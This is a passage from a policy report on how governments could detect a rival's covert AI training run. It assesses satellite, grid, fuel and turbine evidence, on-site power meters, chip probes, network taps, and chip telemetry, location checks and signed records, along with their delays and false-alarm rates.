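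The American regional figures come from the Energy Information Administration and the Chinese totals from the National Energy Administration. A change in electricity use on the first day of a month in China would appear in the totals about six or seven weeks later, combined with the rest of the sector's consumption. Satellites are the only source in the table that gives outsiders similar access to both countries.

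Even hourly regional figures would rarely reveal a single site. Suppose a region uses 50 gigawatts and an analyst can predict its demand to within 1%, or 500 megawatts, from the weather and day of the week. If Horinger's 170 megawatts came on at once, demand would shift by about a third of that error. By the formula for the minimum delay, detecting the shift with one false alarm per thousand checks takes about 120 readings, or four months of daily ones. Hourly readings would give 120 in five days, but a wrong weather forecast distorts many hours in a row, so the real wait would be much longer. Detecting a one-gigawatt site would take only about four readings. Large sites usually start up in stages, though, and each stage would be harder to detect than the whole.

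Disturbances on the grid sometimes reveal more. On 10 July 2024, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia caused data centres to switch to backup power, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand suddenly disappeared from the grid across 25 to 30 substations. A similar fault in July 2026 removed more than 3,000 megawatts, according to Mughees and colleagues. Such an event shows the operator roughly how much data-centre load a district has at that moment. Grid sensors also picked up a steady oscillation of about 15 cycles a second that persisted for months in 2022 and 2023, and a 2025 investigation for the utility Dominion Energy traced it to a single campus. Nobody can schedule these events, and a foreign analyst would need the operator's sensors to use them in time.

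Fuel deliveries can also reveal activity at a site that generates its own electricity. A gas plant generating one gigawatt at 35% efficiency burns roughly 6.5 million cubic metres of gas a day. The gas arrives by pipeline, so there are no road deliveries to photograph. However, pipeline companies in the United States post scheduled deliveries daily for many points on interstate lines, so an analyst could notice a new customer of that size there within days. Diesel for backup generators comes by lorry, and a satellite that photographs the site every five days will miss most deliveries.

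### The turbines at Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced its Memphis data centre on 5 June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines there to supplement the grid. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm that opposes the project, had heard of them from residents by 1 August. It asked the county health department for the permits, and the department had none. Eight months later, on 31 March 2025, a photographer on a flight arranged for SELC took pictures in which 35 turbines are visible.

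None of those 35 turbines had a permit when the photographs appeared. SELC's timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, shows that in April 2025 xAI had only applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The county approved it on 2 July. Press reports wrongly treated the 15 as already permitted. Data Center Dynamics, for example, wrote that xAI had more than double the number it was allowed to operate.

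The photographs could not show how many turbines were running. In April, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were. SELC arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, and by 24 April it had images showing heat from more than 30. Willison, a software developer and blogger, cites a count of 33 from the *Guardian*. SELC was campaigning against xAI, but a turbine that is off is unlikely to have a hot exhaust, and the images contradicted the mayor within about two weeks. Counting the turbines had taken eight months from the first reports because nobody had flown over the site with a camera.

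A foreign state usually can't repeat this because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, aircraft need permission to enter the airspace. A satellite thermal pixel 3.5 metres across is wider than a lorry trailer, so a satellite could more easily show that a row of trailer-mounted turbines was hot than count them.

xAI's next plant has had more scrutiny from space. To power Colossus 2, the company brought 27 turbines with a capacity of nearly 500 megawatts to Southaven, Mississippi, in late 2025, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. Neighbours began complaining about the noise in November, which SELC considers the first public sign that the turbines were running. The legal argument continues. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*,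 reported in November that a federal court had refused to dismiss a suit accusing SpaceX, which now owns the plant, of operating turbines illegally.

*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* tests whether a satellite alone could have detected the start-up. NASA's TEMPO instrument measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every hour, in pixels of 2 by 4.5 kilometres. One image is too noisy to show a single plant, so the researchers collected two weeks of cloud-free images, rotated them to align the wind direction, and averaged them. They then subtracted the pollution from before the turbines arrived. They corrected the scale by comparing the method with exhaust sensors at seven power plants, where it had underestimated emissions by a factor of 1.78.

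The plume first appeared in December 2025, at about 530 ± 220 kilograms an hour. Neighbours had therefore noticed the plant some weeks before the satellite method could detect it. Used routinely, the method would produce its first complete two-week average 14 to 28 days after a start-up. The study came out in August 2026, about eight months after the first detection.

Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests that xAI ran only part of the fleet at first. After February, emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour. The company's permit for 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls implies about 47 kilograms an hour, which the method could not have detected. The satellite found this plant because most of its turbines lacked the controls. A rival that fitted controls, or drew its power from the grid as most data centres do, would leave no such plume.

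### A busy site may be serving customers or training

Heat and electricity use are good signs that a site has started up. Whether they can also reveal a change of use depends on how much the two kinds of work differ in total power use.

Mughees and colleagues describe how power use differs between training and inference. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so over hours it resembles a steady industrial load. Its power does fall sharply for a few seconds at a time, toward 20–25% of full load, when chips wait for one another or save their progress. Power use for inference rises and falls daily and weekly with users' habits. Total power is comparable, so a single thermal image or monthly electricity bill would hardly distinguish the two.

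Repeated heat readings might reveal that a site has switched from serving customers to training a model. If a site that only serves customers ran at 60% of its peak power before dawn and 100% in the evening, switching it to a training run at a steady 90% would raise the pre-dawn reading by half. DeepSeek's planned inference site in Inner Mongolia is a candidate for this test. An analyst would need pre-dawn and evening readings from before and after the switch, and one HotSat satellite may take weeks to collect them.

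A flat power load may come from a large training run or from an ordinary mixture of work, because an operator can fill the quiet hours with other jobs. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, simulated a data centre in which customers' requests get chips first and queued jobs, such as training runs, take whatever is left. They used records of 98,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT and 44 million requests to Microsoft's language-model services. Total power varied less in mixed sites than in sites that did only one kind of work, because queued jobs ran when customers sent fewer requests.

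Power use at mixed sites still rose and fell quickly over 15 minutes, because requests arrive unevenly. These swings might distinguish them from a single large training run, but only for someone with frequent readings, such as the operator of a meter on the site. The simulation leaves out cooling, batteries and backup generators, all of which change the power a site draws from the grid. Jobs at a university computing centre are also much smaller than a frontier training run.

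A flat load is only weak evidence of a dash. As a rough illustration, if 90% of dashes would produce a flat load and 60% of ordinary busy sites also have one, finding one would raise an analyst's suspicion that a given site has joined a dash from 1% to about 1.5%.

Low power draw is more informative than high power draw because it limits how much computing a site can do. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, 50 megawatts can keep about 24,000 H100-equivalents busy. Running at 40% of peak performance, those chips would need about two months for a run of 10^26 operations, compared with 18 days for the full site. If an analyst could establish that Horinger was drawing only 50 megawatts, they could rule out a fast run there, whatever software the chips were running. That conclusion would hold only until the load rose again, which could happen the same day.

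## Power meters and network taps installed at the site

A large training run and a busy chatbot service use electricity quite differently from second to second, even when their hourly totals match. Satellites and a utility's hourly records cannot track changes that fast. A meter on the site's own supply cable can, but inspectors may install one only if the rival agrees. With the same consent, they could install network taps, which record the data passing along a cable.

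### Why a training run pulses

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model at once. Each chip processes its own batch of examples and calculates how the model should change. The chips then pause to exchange results so they all start the next round with the same updated model. No chip can start that round until the slowest has finished, so they stay in step.

A chip uses far less power while it waits for the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI racks, describes an H100's power falling by 80% almost instantly. Because the chips pause together, the whole site's demand falls too, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) traces this drop from the racks through the substation to the grid connection. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models a training site that runs about one round a second. In the model,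 computation fills 55–80% of each round, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. If the chips at such a site used 100 megawatts, its demand would swing by about 30 megawatts roughly once a second.

Power draw during inference has no such regular pattern. The serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing.

### Following the rhythm

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a single meter could detect the regular rhythm of AI training in a facility's power use. Companies keep their facility measurements private, so the paper simulated them, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and its own model for inference. In half of the simulated records, one large training run took 90% of the AI load, and in the other half inference took its place. Every record lasted five minutes and included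 eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background.

The beat of a real run drifts, because an overheating chip or a congested cable slows every round until someone fixes it. A test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The researchers therefore borrowed a technique known as Viterbi tracking, which sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch wanders. It has five steps:

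1. Cut the five-minute record into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power swings at each of 23 rates between 0.3 and 1.7 pulses a second.
3. Compare each measurement with the median for that piece, so that a busy spell doesn't look like a beat.
4. Search for the sequence of rates, one per piece, that stays on strong swings with few jumps between neighbouring rates.
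5. Average the score along that best sequence and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold.

In symbols, if S is the power of the swing at a given rate and M the median for the piece,

score = (sum of ln(S/M) along the path − number of one-rate jumps) / 36

A training run scores high because one slowly changing rate stays strong throughout. Inference also yields a best path, but that path only connects chance fluctuations. One simulated inference record scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

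With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every run with small drift and 96% of runs with extreme drift. A conventional fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with a perfectly steady beat, 59% with slight drift and 23% with moderate drift.

A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second. It fell to 32% when each reading averaged over a full second, because the peaks and troughs cancelled out. The minimum of two readings a second assumes the meter lacks the filter that many instruments use to remove fast signals. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4 readings a second.

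### Three false alarms a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a 1% false-alarm rate per window, a site that never trains anything would set off about three alarms a day, with only about a 6% chance of a day without one. If all 633 large Chinese data centres that Hanso counted had meters, inspectors would face some 1,800 false alarms daily. A real training run would set off alarms in nearly all 288 windows, so inspectors can easily tell the two cases apart if they combine results across windows before acting.

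Kimpson and colleagues combine them by multiplication. They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run, and work out the share p that scored at least as high. The window then contributes a factor of

1 / (2√p)

to a running total that starts at one. They raise an alarm when the total passes 1,000, which keeps the chance of ever accusing an innocent site at or below 0.1%, provided the windows are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the test raised three false alarms.

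Under this rule, a window that beats all 5,000 comparisons contributes a factor of about 35, so two in a row trigger the alarm after ten minutes, the earliest it can come. A window that barely passes the 1% threshold contributes a factor of five, so the alarm takes five of them, or 25 minutes. At a site the size of Colossus II, a run of 10^26 operations would be a tenth complete after about three hours, so an undisguised run would trigger the alarm before then.

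Those figures assume that training starts when the test does. During ordinary operation the total shrinks by about 18% in a typical window, so a day of inference lowers it by about 24 orders of magnitude. If the site switched to training on the second day, the alarm would need about 90 minutes of the strongest possible evidence to go off. After a month of inference, it would need about 39 hours. Inspectors could avoid this delay by restarting the total every day. Each site would then have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, or about 19 false alarms a month across 633 sites, which a team could plausibly investigate.

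Under the strongest concealment that Kimpson and colleagues tried, the pooled test still detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the rest would have gone undetected no matter how long the test ran. In a small trial, however, the concealment nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model equally well.

A rival could also spread one run over several sites, all of which would then pulse together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose searching for this in the readings that grid operators already take once a second at each substation. Their index is the share of all the variation that one common pattern can explain. For N sites with an average correlation ρ between them,

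index = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The index is 0.33 for three unrelated sites and 0.87 when their correlation is 0.8. A CUSUM test, which keeps a running total, turns the index into an alarm. On a simulated grid with three AI data centres, the method separated shared episodes from normal operation by a wide margin. Chaudhary and colleagues assume episodes of 10 to 30 seconds, far slower than the one-second beat, so the two studies differ on what a grid operator would see. The method needs no new equipment, but a foreign government would have to persuade the operator to share its data.

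### Other rhythms, and training without one

All of the tracker's results come from simulation. The training half of the model rests on published measurements, but nobody has checked the inference half against a real service, and the false-alarm rate depends on the inference half. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) provides some public data for a first check. It gives the power of H100 chips, recorded ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and inference, on up to 16 servers of four chips each. The equipment itself reported these readings, and a meter on the supply cable would record a less detailed version.

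A regular beat also doesn't prove that a model is in training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that involve no training, including a scientific program with a repeating cycle, a power controller that switches up and down, and customer requests arriving at fixed intervals. Three different classifiers labelled all five as training in at least 97% of records. Pooling makes this error worse, because evidence from a faulty controller that beats all day accumulates just as it would from a real run. Astronomers keep lists of known instrumental tones and discard any signal that matches one. Inspectors could compile a similar list for each site, but only after spending time there studying its equipment. If an agreement allows small training runs, their beats will appear as well.

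Some sites may have no beat to find, because utilities have begun to limit these swings. The American utility Southern Company allows a facility no more than 10 megawatts of variation at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). To comply, the 100-megawatt example above would have to cut its swing by about two thirds. In the simulations, halving the swing around the beat's frequency barely affected the tracker, while a 90% cut in the wrong place roughly halved its detection rate. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that has already removed the training pulses completely on a region-scale cluster, to protect the grid. Where batteries or rack equipment do the smoothing, inspectors can place the meter between that equipment and the chips, but an agreement that relies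 on metering would also have to cover smoothing by software.

The method is weakest for the kinds of work that now drive much of AI progress. Reinforcement learning can spend most of its time generating answers, as it did in the CantoneseLLM project, so its power draw may look largely like that of a chatbot service. Kimpson and colleagues restrict their claims to synchronised training with a beat inside the searched range. For a simulated run with irregular rounds, the three classifiers' detection rates ranged from 47% to 100%. Automated research would probably consist of many small experiments, each with its own faint beat. The tracker is designed not to flag such jobs, because the researchers set its threshold with small training jobs running in the background, so it might never detect a dash that relied on faster software research.

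### Probes clamped to single chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. The probe's output doesn't pass through software that the operator controls, unlike the chip's built-in readings. They collected 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models that weren't in its training data.

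Training was recognizable mainly by the step in which the chip updates the model. That step depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the current briefly drops and its fluctuations change. When Gargiulo and Kulp disguised the training, their best detector still caught at least 98% of it.

At 97% accuracy, about 520 of the 17,280 five-second recordings that one chip produces each day would be mislabeled. Inspectors would have to pool these labels too, over time and across chips. The experiment also used only one chip of one type, and no model in it had more than 21 billion parameters.

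*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what a chip will do, inspectors record the current while it does that work, and software then flags anything that looks different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 and ran the software as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm whenever it flagged three of five successive windows. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically three seconds after the training began.

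The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes. The data on active inference cover too little time to rule out a true rate of six false alarms an hour. Even one every 8.8 hours would mean about 18,000 an hour across the 160,000 chips that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia. A large training run occupies thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could wait until many alarms sound together before responding. That helps only if false alarms on different chips are independent, and a software update that changes the declared work could set off every probe in the building.

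The monitor's weak point is its reference recordings. When Kimpson left one permitted activity out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip spent on that activity. With a reference recorded on a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Worse, an operator who corrupted the reference could hide training without triggering an alarm. Inspectors would need to witness the recordings and regularly run some known training to check that the monitor still responds.

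### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network tap on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. For each block of traffic, the tap calculates a hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint. Changing the block changes the hash, and nobody can recover the contents from the hash. The inspecting side receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the traffic.

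Later the inspectors pick hashes at random. For each one, the operator has to produce the matching traffic and rerun the computation behind it in a separate facility that both sides have secured. If the rerun yields the same hash, the record was honest. If a share f of the records is false, k random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If 1% were false, 299 checks would give a 95% chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much traffic the site handles.

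The time needed for checking depends mostly on how much traffic each hash covers. Cankaya and colleagues point out that with one hash a month, each check would mean recomputing a month's work. At the other extreme, a hash for every packet would fill about 200 petabytes a year at a site with 100,000 chips. The table works out the cases in between, assuming that the checking facility has 1,000 chips of the same speed:

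| Traffic covered by one hash | Hashes to store each year | Time to rerun 3,200 samples |
|---|---|---|
| One millisecond | 1 terabyte | 5 minutes |
| One second | 1 gigabyte | 3.7 days |
| One minute | 17 megabytes | 7 months |

These times are lower limits because the facility must also reprocess the customers' prompts before it can reproduce the answers. Short blocks are clearly worth the storage. The operator's own archive is much larger, at up to 1,260 petabytes a year, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the drives would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a site.

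The delay then depends more on the interval between samples than on the checking. With one-second blocks and monthly samples, the delay formula gives an average of about 20 days from the first false record to a finding. With one-millisecond blocks and daily samples, the average is about 13 hours.

But a hidden training run needn't create any false record while it lasts, because the taps sit at the site's outer boundary and the chips exchange their results inside it. Cankaya and colleagues aim to catch the finished model as it leaves the site, which could be months after the run began. In their worst case, a one-terabyte model could still leave undetected in just under three days. The records help sooner if inspectors use them for the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that measuring total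 power use alone only weakly limits how much computation can be hidden, and that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work.

Taps between chips could observe the data passing from one to another. According to Baker and colleagues, capturing all of it would require redesigning the hardware beside the chips, and the taps would be useless against encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the key. Taps between servers or racks are easier to add but capture less.

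### How long before the first reading

These delays start from the day the equipment works. Before that, the two governments have to agree on what to install, and each has reason to distrust the other's devices, which could hide a microphone or a means of sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that both sides examine, overseeing the factory jointly, scanning the finished devices and taking apart a random sample. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration version of their gateway in a few months, but nobody has tested one yet.

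The number of devices depends on how exact the check has to be. Each site needs only one or a few facility meters. Baker and colleagues think that precise checks may take one sensor or tap per chip, so millions would have to be made and fitted, but that one per rack would be enough if both sides accept larger errors. If a technician needs ten minutes to fit a probe, 100 technicians would take about 33 working days to fit one to each of DeepSeek's 160,000 chips.

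Calibration adds more time. Kimpson and colleagues compared each window with 5,000 simulated ones, but at a real site inspectors would want real recordings made while no large training run was under way. Collecting 5,000 five-minute windows takes just over 17 days, and someone has to make sure that the operator isn't training during that time. Before monitoring can start, the schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten review also require states to gather their chips into sites that inspectors can watch, which is a larger task than calibration. A state that waited for signs of a dash before proposing these measures would probably still be negotiating when the dash ended.

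Once the meters are running, a pooled alarm could come within half an hour of a change of use. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which does not establish a violation. Inspectors would then have to rule out a batch job or a faulty controller, and how long that takes depends on how quickly the rival lets them in.

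## Reports from the chips themselves

AI chips already measure much of what an outside meter would, and software can read an Nvidia chip's telemetry without slowing the chip down. With its owner's cooperation, a chip could report where it is, how hard it is working and what it has run. Such reports can arrive within seconds, but in most cases it would take years to fit chips with reporting that a foreign government could trust.

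### Where a chip is

Inspectors can check a chip's location by timing its answers. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits, and the server measures how long the signed number takes to come back. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number changes every time. A signal in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which is 100 kilometres there and back, so with times in milliseconds

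maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × (round-trip time − signing time)

If inspectors don't know how long signing takes, they can assume it takes no time, which makes the circle around the server too wide but never too small.

Suppose a cloud company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from the server in Singapore that checks their location. If the cable follows a 450-kilometre route and the chip takes a millisecond to sign its reply, the reply arrives 5.5 milliseconds after the server sends its request. That places the chip within 550 kilometres of Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and at least 17 even over a radio link at the speed of light. The check can therefore show which region a chip is in, but it cannot distinguish between two buildings 20 kilometres apart, because the 0.2-millisecond difference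 is smaller than the delay that ordinary network traffic can add.

Each millisecond of unexplained delay in a chip's reply adds 100 kilometres to the radius of the circle where the chip could be. Using servers in several cities narrows the area, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap. But a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, so the method is better at confirming that a chip is near an approved place than at finding one that has left.

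A server could repeat the check every few minutes at almost no cost. Daily checks would be enough to catch a move, since shipping and reinstalling thousands of chips takes more than a day. The first sign of a move would be missed responses, because chips can't respond while they are being shipped.

Location reports would help most with counting the chips already installed. If every chip had its own key, inspectors could count the chips at Horinger from their responses instead of relying on the estimate of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The reports would not show a change in how the chips are used, because the chips stay where they are.

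### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software that reports where its chips are. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) describes a service that tracks chips in real time and has no "kill switch" for turning them off remotely. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 and called it "opt-in". In May 2026 the company released it free to all customers under the name Fleet Intelligence, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

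*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would make its fleet intelligence software mandatory for non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips. The software verifies each chip's identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must also join a monitoring programme to become official partners, according to a press report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

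Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide from all makers. The new requirement will raise the number monitored, but it applies only to companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, so smuggled chips will probably not be covered.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make location checks a legal requirement. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 to keep smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as practicable (both quoted in Rehman, 2026,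 *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

A signal from the chip is only one way to meet that requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements, and location pings. Rehman notes that the Commerce Department would choose among these options and that any one of them would be enough. The choice affects detection time, because a daily ping would reveal a missing chip within a day, while a chip could be missing for months before a periodic audit found out.

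In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could implement them. According to Newsroom America, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has decided to make customers use a location tool, which supports Foster's account, at least for checks that run as software.

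By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and two other chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval leaders needed to attach the three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. If the bill becomes law this month with the committee's timetable unchanged, the Commerce Department's deadline will be December 2027. One of the other bills would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, so few of the newest chips that carry a tracking feature would enter China legally.

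China has objected to the whole package. In July, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, said Beijing would "firmly reject" negative content about China in the defence bill and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese officials have also warned Nvidia against building tracking features or possible backdoors into its chips. Beijing treats location tracking as a security threat, so it is unlikely to agree to more revealing reports.

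### How hard a chip is working

The strongest public test of telemetry is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They used nine readings that Nvidia's standard management software takes once a second. The readings cover how busy the processor and memory are, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received. None exposes a customer's code, data or model. Every Nvidia processor since the Pascal generation of 2016 supports them.

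Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, totalling about 117 chip-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other activity, such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering or idling. Their software cuts each recording into short windows and calculates 166 numbers for each, such as the average power, the size of its swings and the strength of any repeating pattern. It then combines the results of 400 decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions fitted to labelled examples, to classify each window as training or not.

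The classifier was right 98.15% of the time with five-second windows and 98.21% with 30-second windows. With the 30-second windows, it caught 98.9% of training and had a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Since longer windows add little accuracy, an alert could come within 15 seconds. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on the hardest disguised workloads, all previously unseen, it detected between 43% and 87% of them.

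Timing matters more than the amount of arithmetic. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 inference set-ups and similar non-training jobs had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training. A simple threshold on that ratio would misclassify about a third of these jobs as training.

A false-positive rate of 3.06% is high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a chip that never trains anything would trigger about 88 false alarms daily. Most of the study's runs were training, so a larger share of its alarms were real than would be at an ordinary site. If only one window in a hundred involved training, about one alarm in four would be real.

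Inspectors could wait for five alarms in a row, which would add two and a half minutes. If errors were independent, the 160,000 chips that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia would then produce about 12 false alarms a day in total. Errors are probably not independent, because an inference job that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their data include no service that answers many users at once. Such services are the main work of a large inference site, so the false-alarm rate there is not yet known.

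The study was also limited to machines with at most eight chips and, for training, to models with at most 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many machines to be just as distinctive, because the chips have to exchange so much data, but they have not tested it.

The detection delay then depends on how often the site uploads its readings. If each reading takes four bytes, a chip produces about three megabytes a day and 160,000 chips produce about half a terabyte, which is easy to send. The table shows how much of a training run of 10^26 operations each of the two sites compared earlier could complete between uploads, running at 40% of peak.

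| Time between uploads | Progress at a site like Horinger | Progress at a site 14 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Under 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 day | 6% | 77% |
| 1 week | 39% | Finished |

Hourly uploads would be fast enough for both sites, while weekly ones would miss a whole run at the larger.

All of this assumes that the readings are accurate and haven't been falsified. Rahman and Tajdari list what a chip would need before inspectors could rely on it: a way to read the values that the owner can't alter, a signature on every report from a key inside the chip, and protected monitoring software that the owner can't replace. Each signed report also needs a new random number, so that nobody can resend old readings. Nvidia's chips gave accurate readings in the one check against an outside meter, in which reported power rose almost watt for watt with power at the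 wall. That check used a single desktop machine and did not test whether an owner could falsify the readings.

The assumption is easier to meet for rented chips. The customer controls its own programs but not the machine they run on, so the cloud company can read the values without trusting the customer. A government could use this to monitor a rival that rents chips abroad. It would need the cloud company's cooperation, or power over the company, but not the rival's consent. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that cloud companies already record chip-hours and chip types for billing. They could add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a threshold.

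### A signed statement of what a chip ran

A signed record would identify the program a chip is running, which power and memory readings can only suggest. Two existing security features could support such records. With secure boot, a chip starts only software that carries an approved signature. With confidential computing, a chip keeps programs and data in protected memory that even the machine's owner can't read, and it can sign a statement of which software it has loaded. According to Baker and colleagues, some versions of these features are already common because they protect against hackers.

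A chip could hash each program as it loads, add the time and a running number, and sign the result. It could then send out this record or store it for inspectors to read on a visit. Inspectors would compare the hashes with a list of programs that the operator had declared. Switching a site from serving customers to training requires loading a different program, so the new hash would appear as soon as the training run started.

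A hash shows that a program is new without showing what it does. Inspectors would need some confidential way to examine the program itself, and the delay would depend on how long the examination took. Routine updates would also produce new hashes, so if engineers updated a chatbot service every week, inspectors would have 52 harmless changes a year to examine for that service alone.

Baker and colleagues think that security features in the chip could eventually have the smallest margins of error of all the methods they compare. They also list unsolved problems, such as how to establish what a program does, and where the model and data sit in memory, when the operator has a reason to hide this. Leading chips would also need openly published, thoroughly tested security designs, and owners might have to replace chips that lack them.

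A count of operations would be simpler than a full record. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its owner can access the counters through the chip's built-in software. Ansari therefore considers reusing them the cheapest option and the weakest against a determined opponent. He also describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small security circuits, spread across the chip, hold an allowance of computation. The chip uses up the allowance as it works and stops when none is left, unless a new licence arrives. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

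Requests for new licences would then serve as reports of chip use. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 6.8 × 10^19 operations a day, so an allowance of 10^20 would last about a day and a half. If a site that usually ran its chips at half that pace began requesting licences twice as often, inspectors would know within days that it was using them more heavily. They would still not know whether it was training models, because every kind of operation counts equally against the allowance.

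### What a missing report proves

A missing report shows that something has changed, but many changes are innocent, such as a broken chip, a replaced server or a failed cable. If 1% of the chips at DeepSeek's planned site missed their daily report for such reasons, there would be 1,600 missing reports on an ordinary day.

Inspectors can calculate how many chips would have to stop reporting to hide a large run. Finishing a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would require about 16,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the site's planned capacity. The 1% of chips that don't report would need five years to finish the same run, so a small, steady share of missing reports is harmless at this threshold.

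A whole site that stops reporting is harder to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that faults cut off a site twice a year and that a rival would cut the reports deliberately, to begin a dash, once in ten years. When a site first stops reporting, a fault is then 20 times more likely than a deliberate cut. If only one fault in fifty lasts longer than two days, while a deliberate cut always does, the odds after two days are 2.5 to 1 that the cut was deliberate. But waiting two days gives the rival time to train. In that time, a site like Horinger would finish 11% of a run of 10^26 operations, and a site 14 times larger would finish all of it.

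A second source can shorten the wait. If chips stop reporting while a meter on the supply cable still shows a full load, they are almost certainly working. If the load has dropped to nothing, the site has probably lost power or shut down. Sequence numbers help after the connection returns, because a chip that worked offline should have stored a record for every missing number. Unanswered location checks are harder to explain, because the chip may be in a lorry, a repair shop or a scrapyard.

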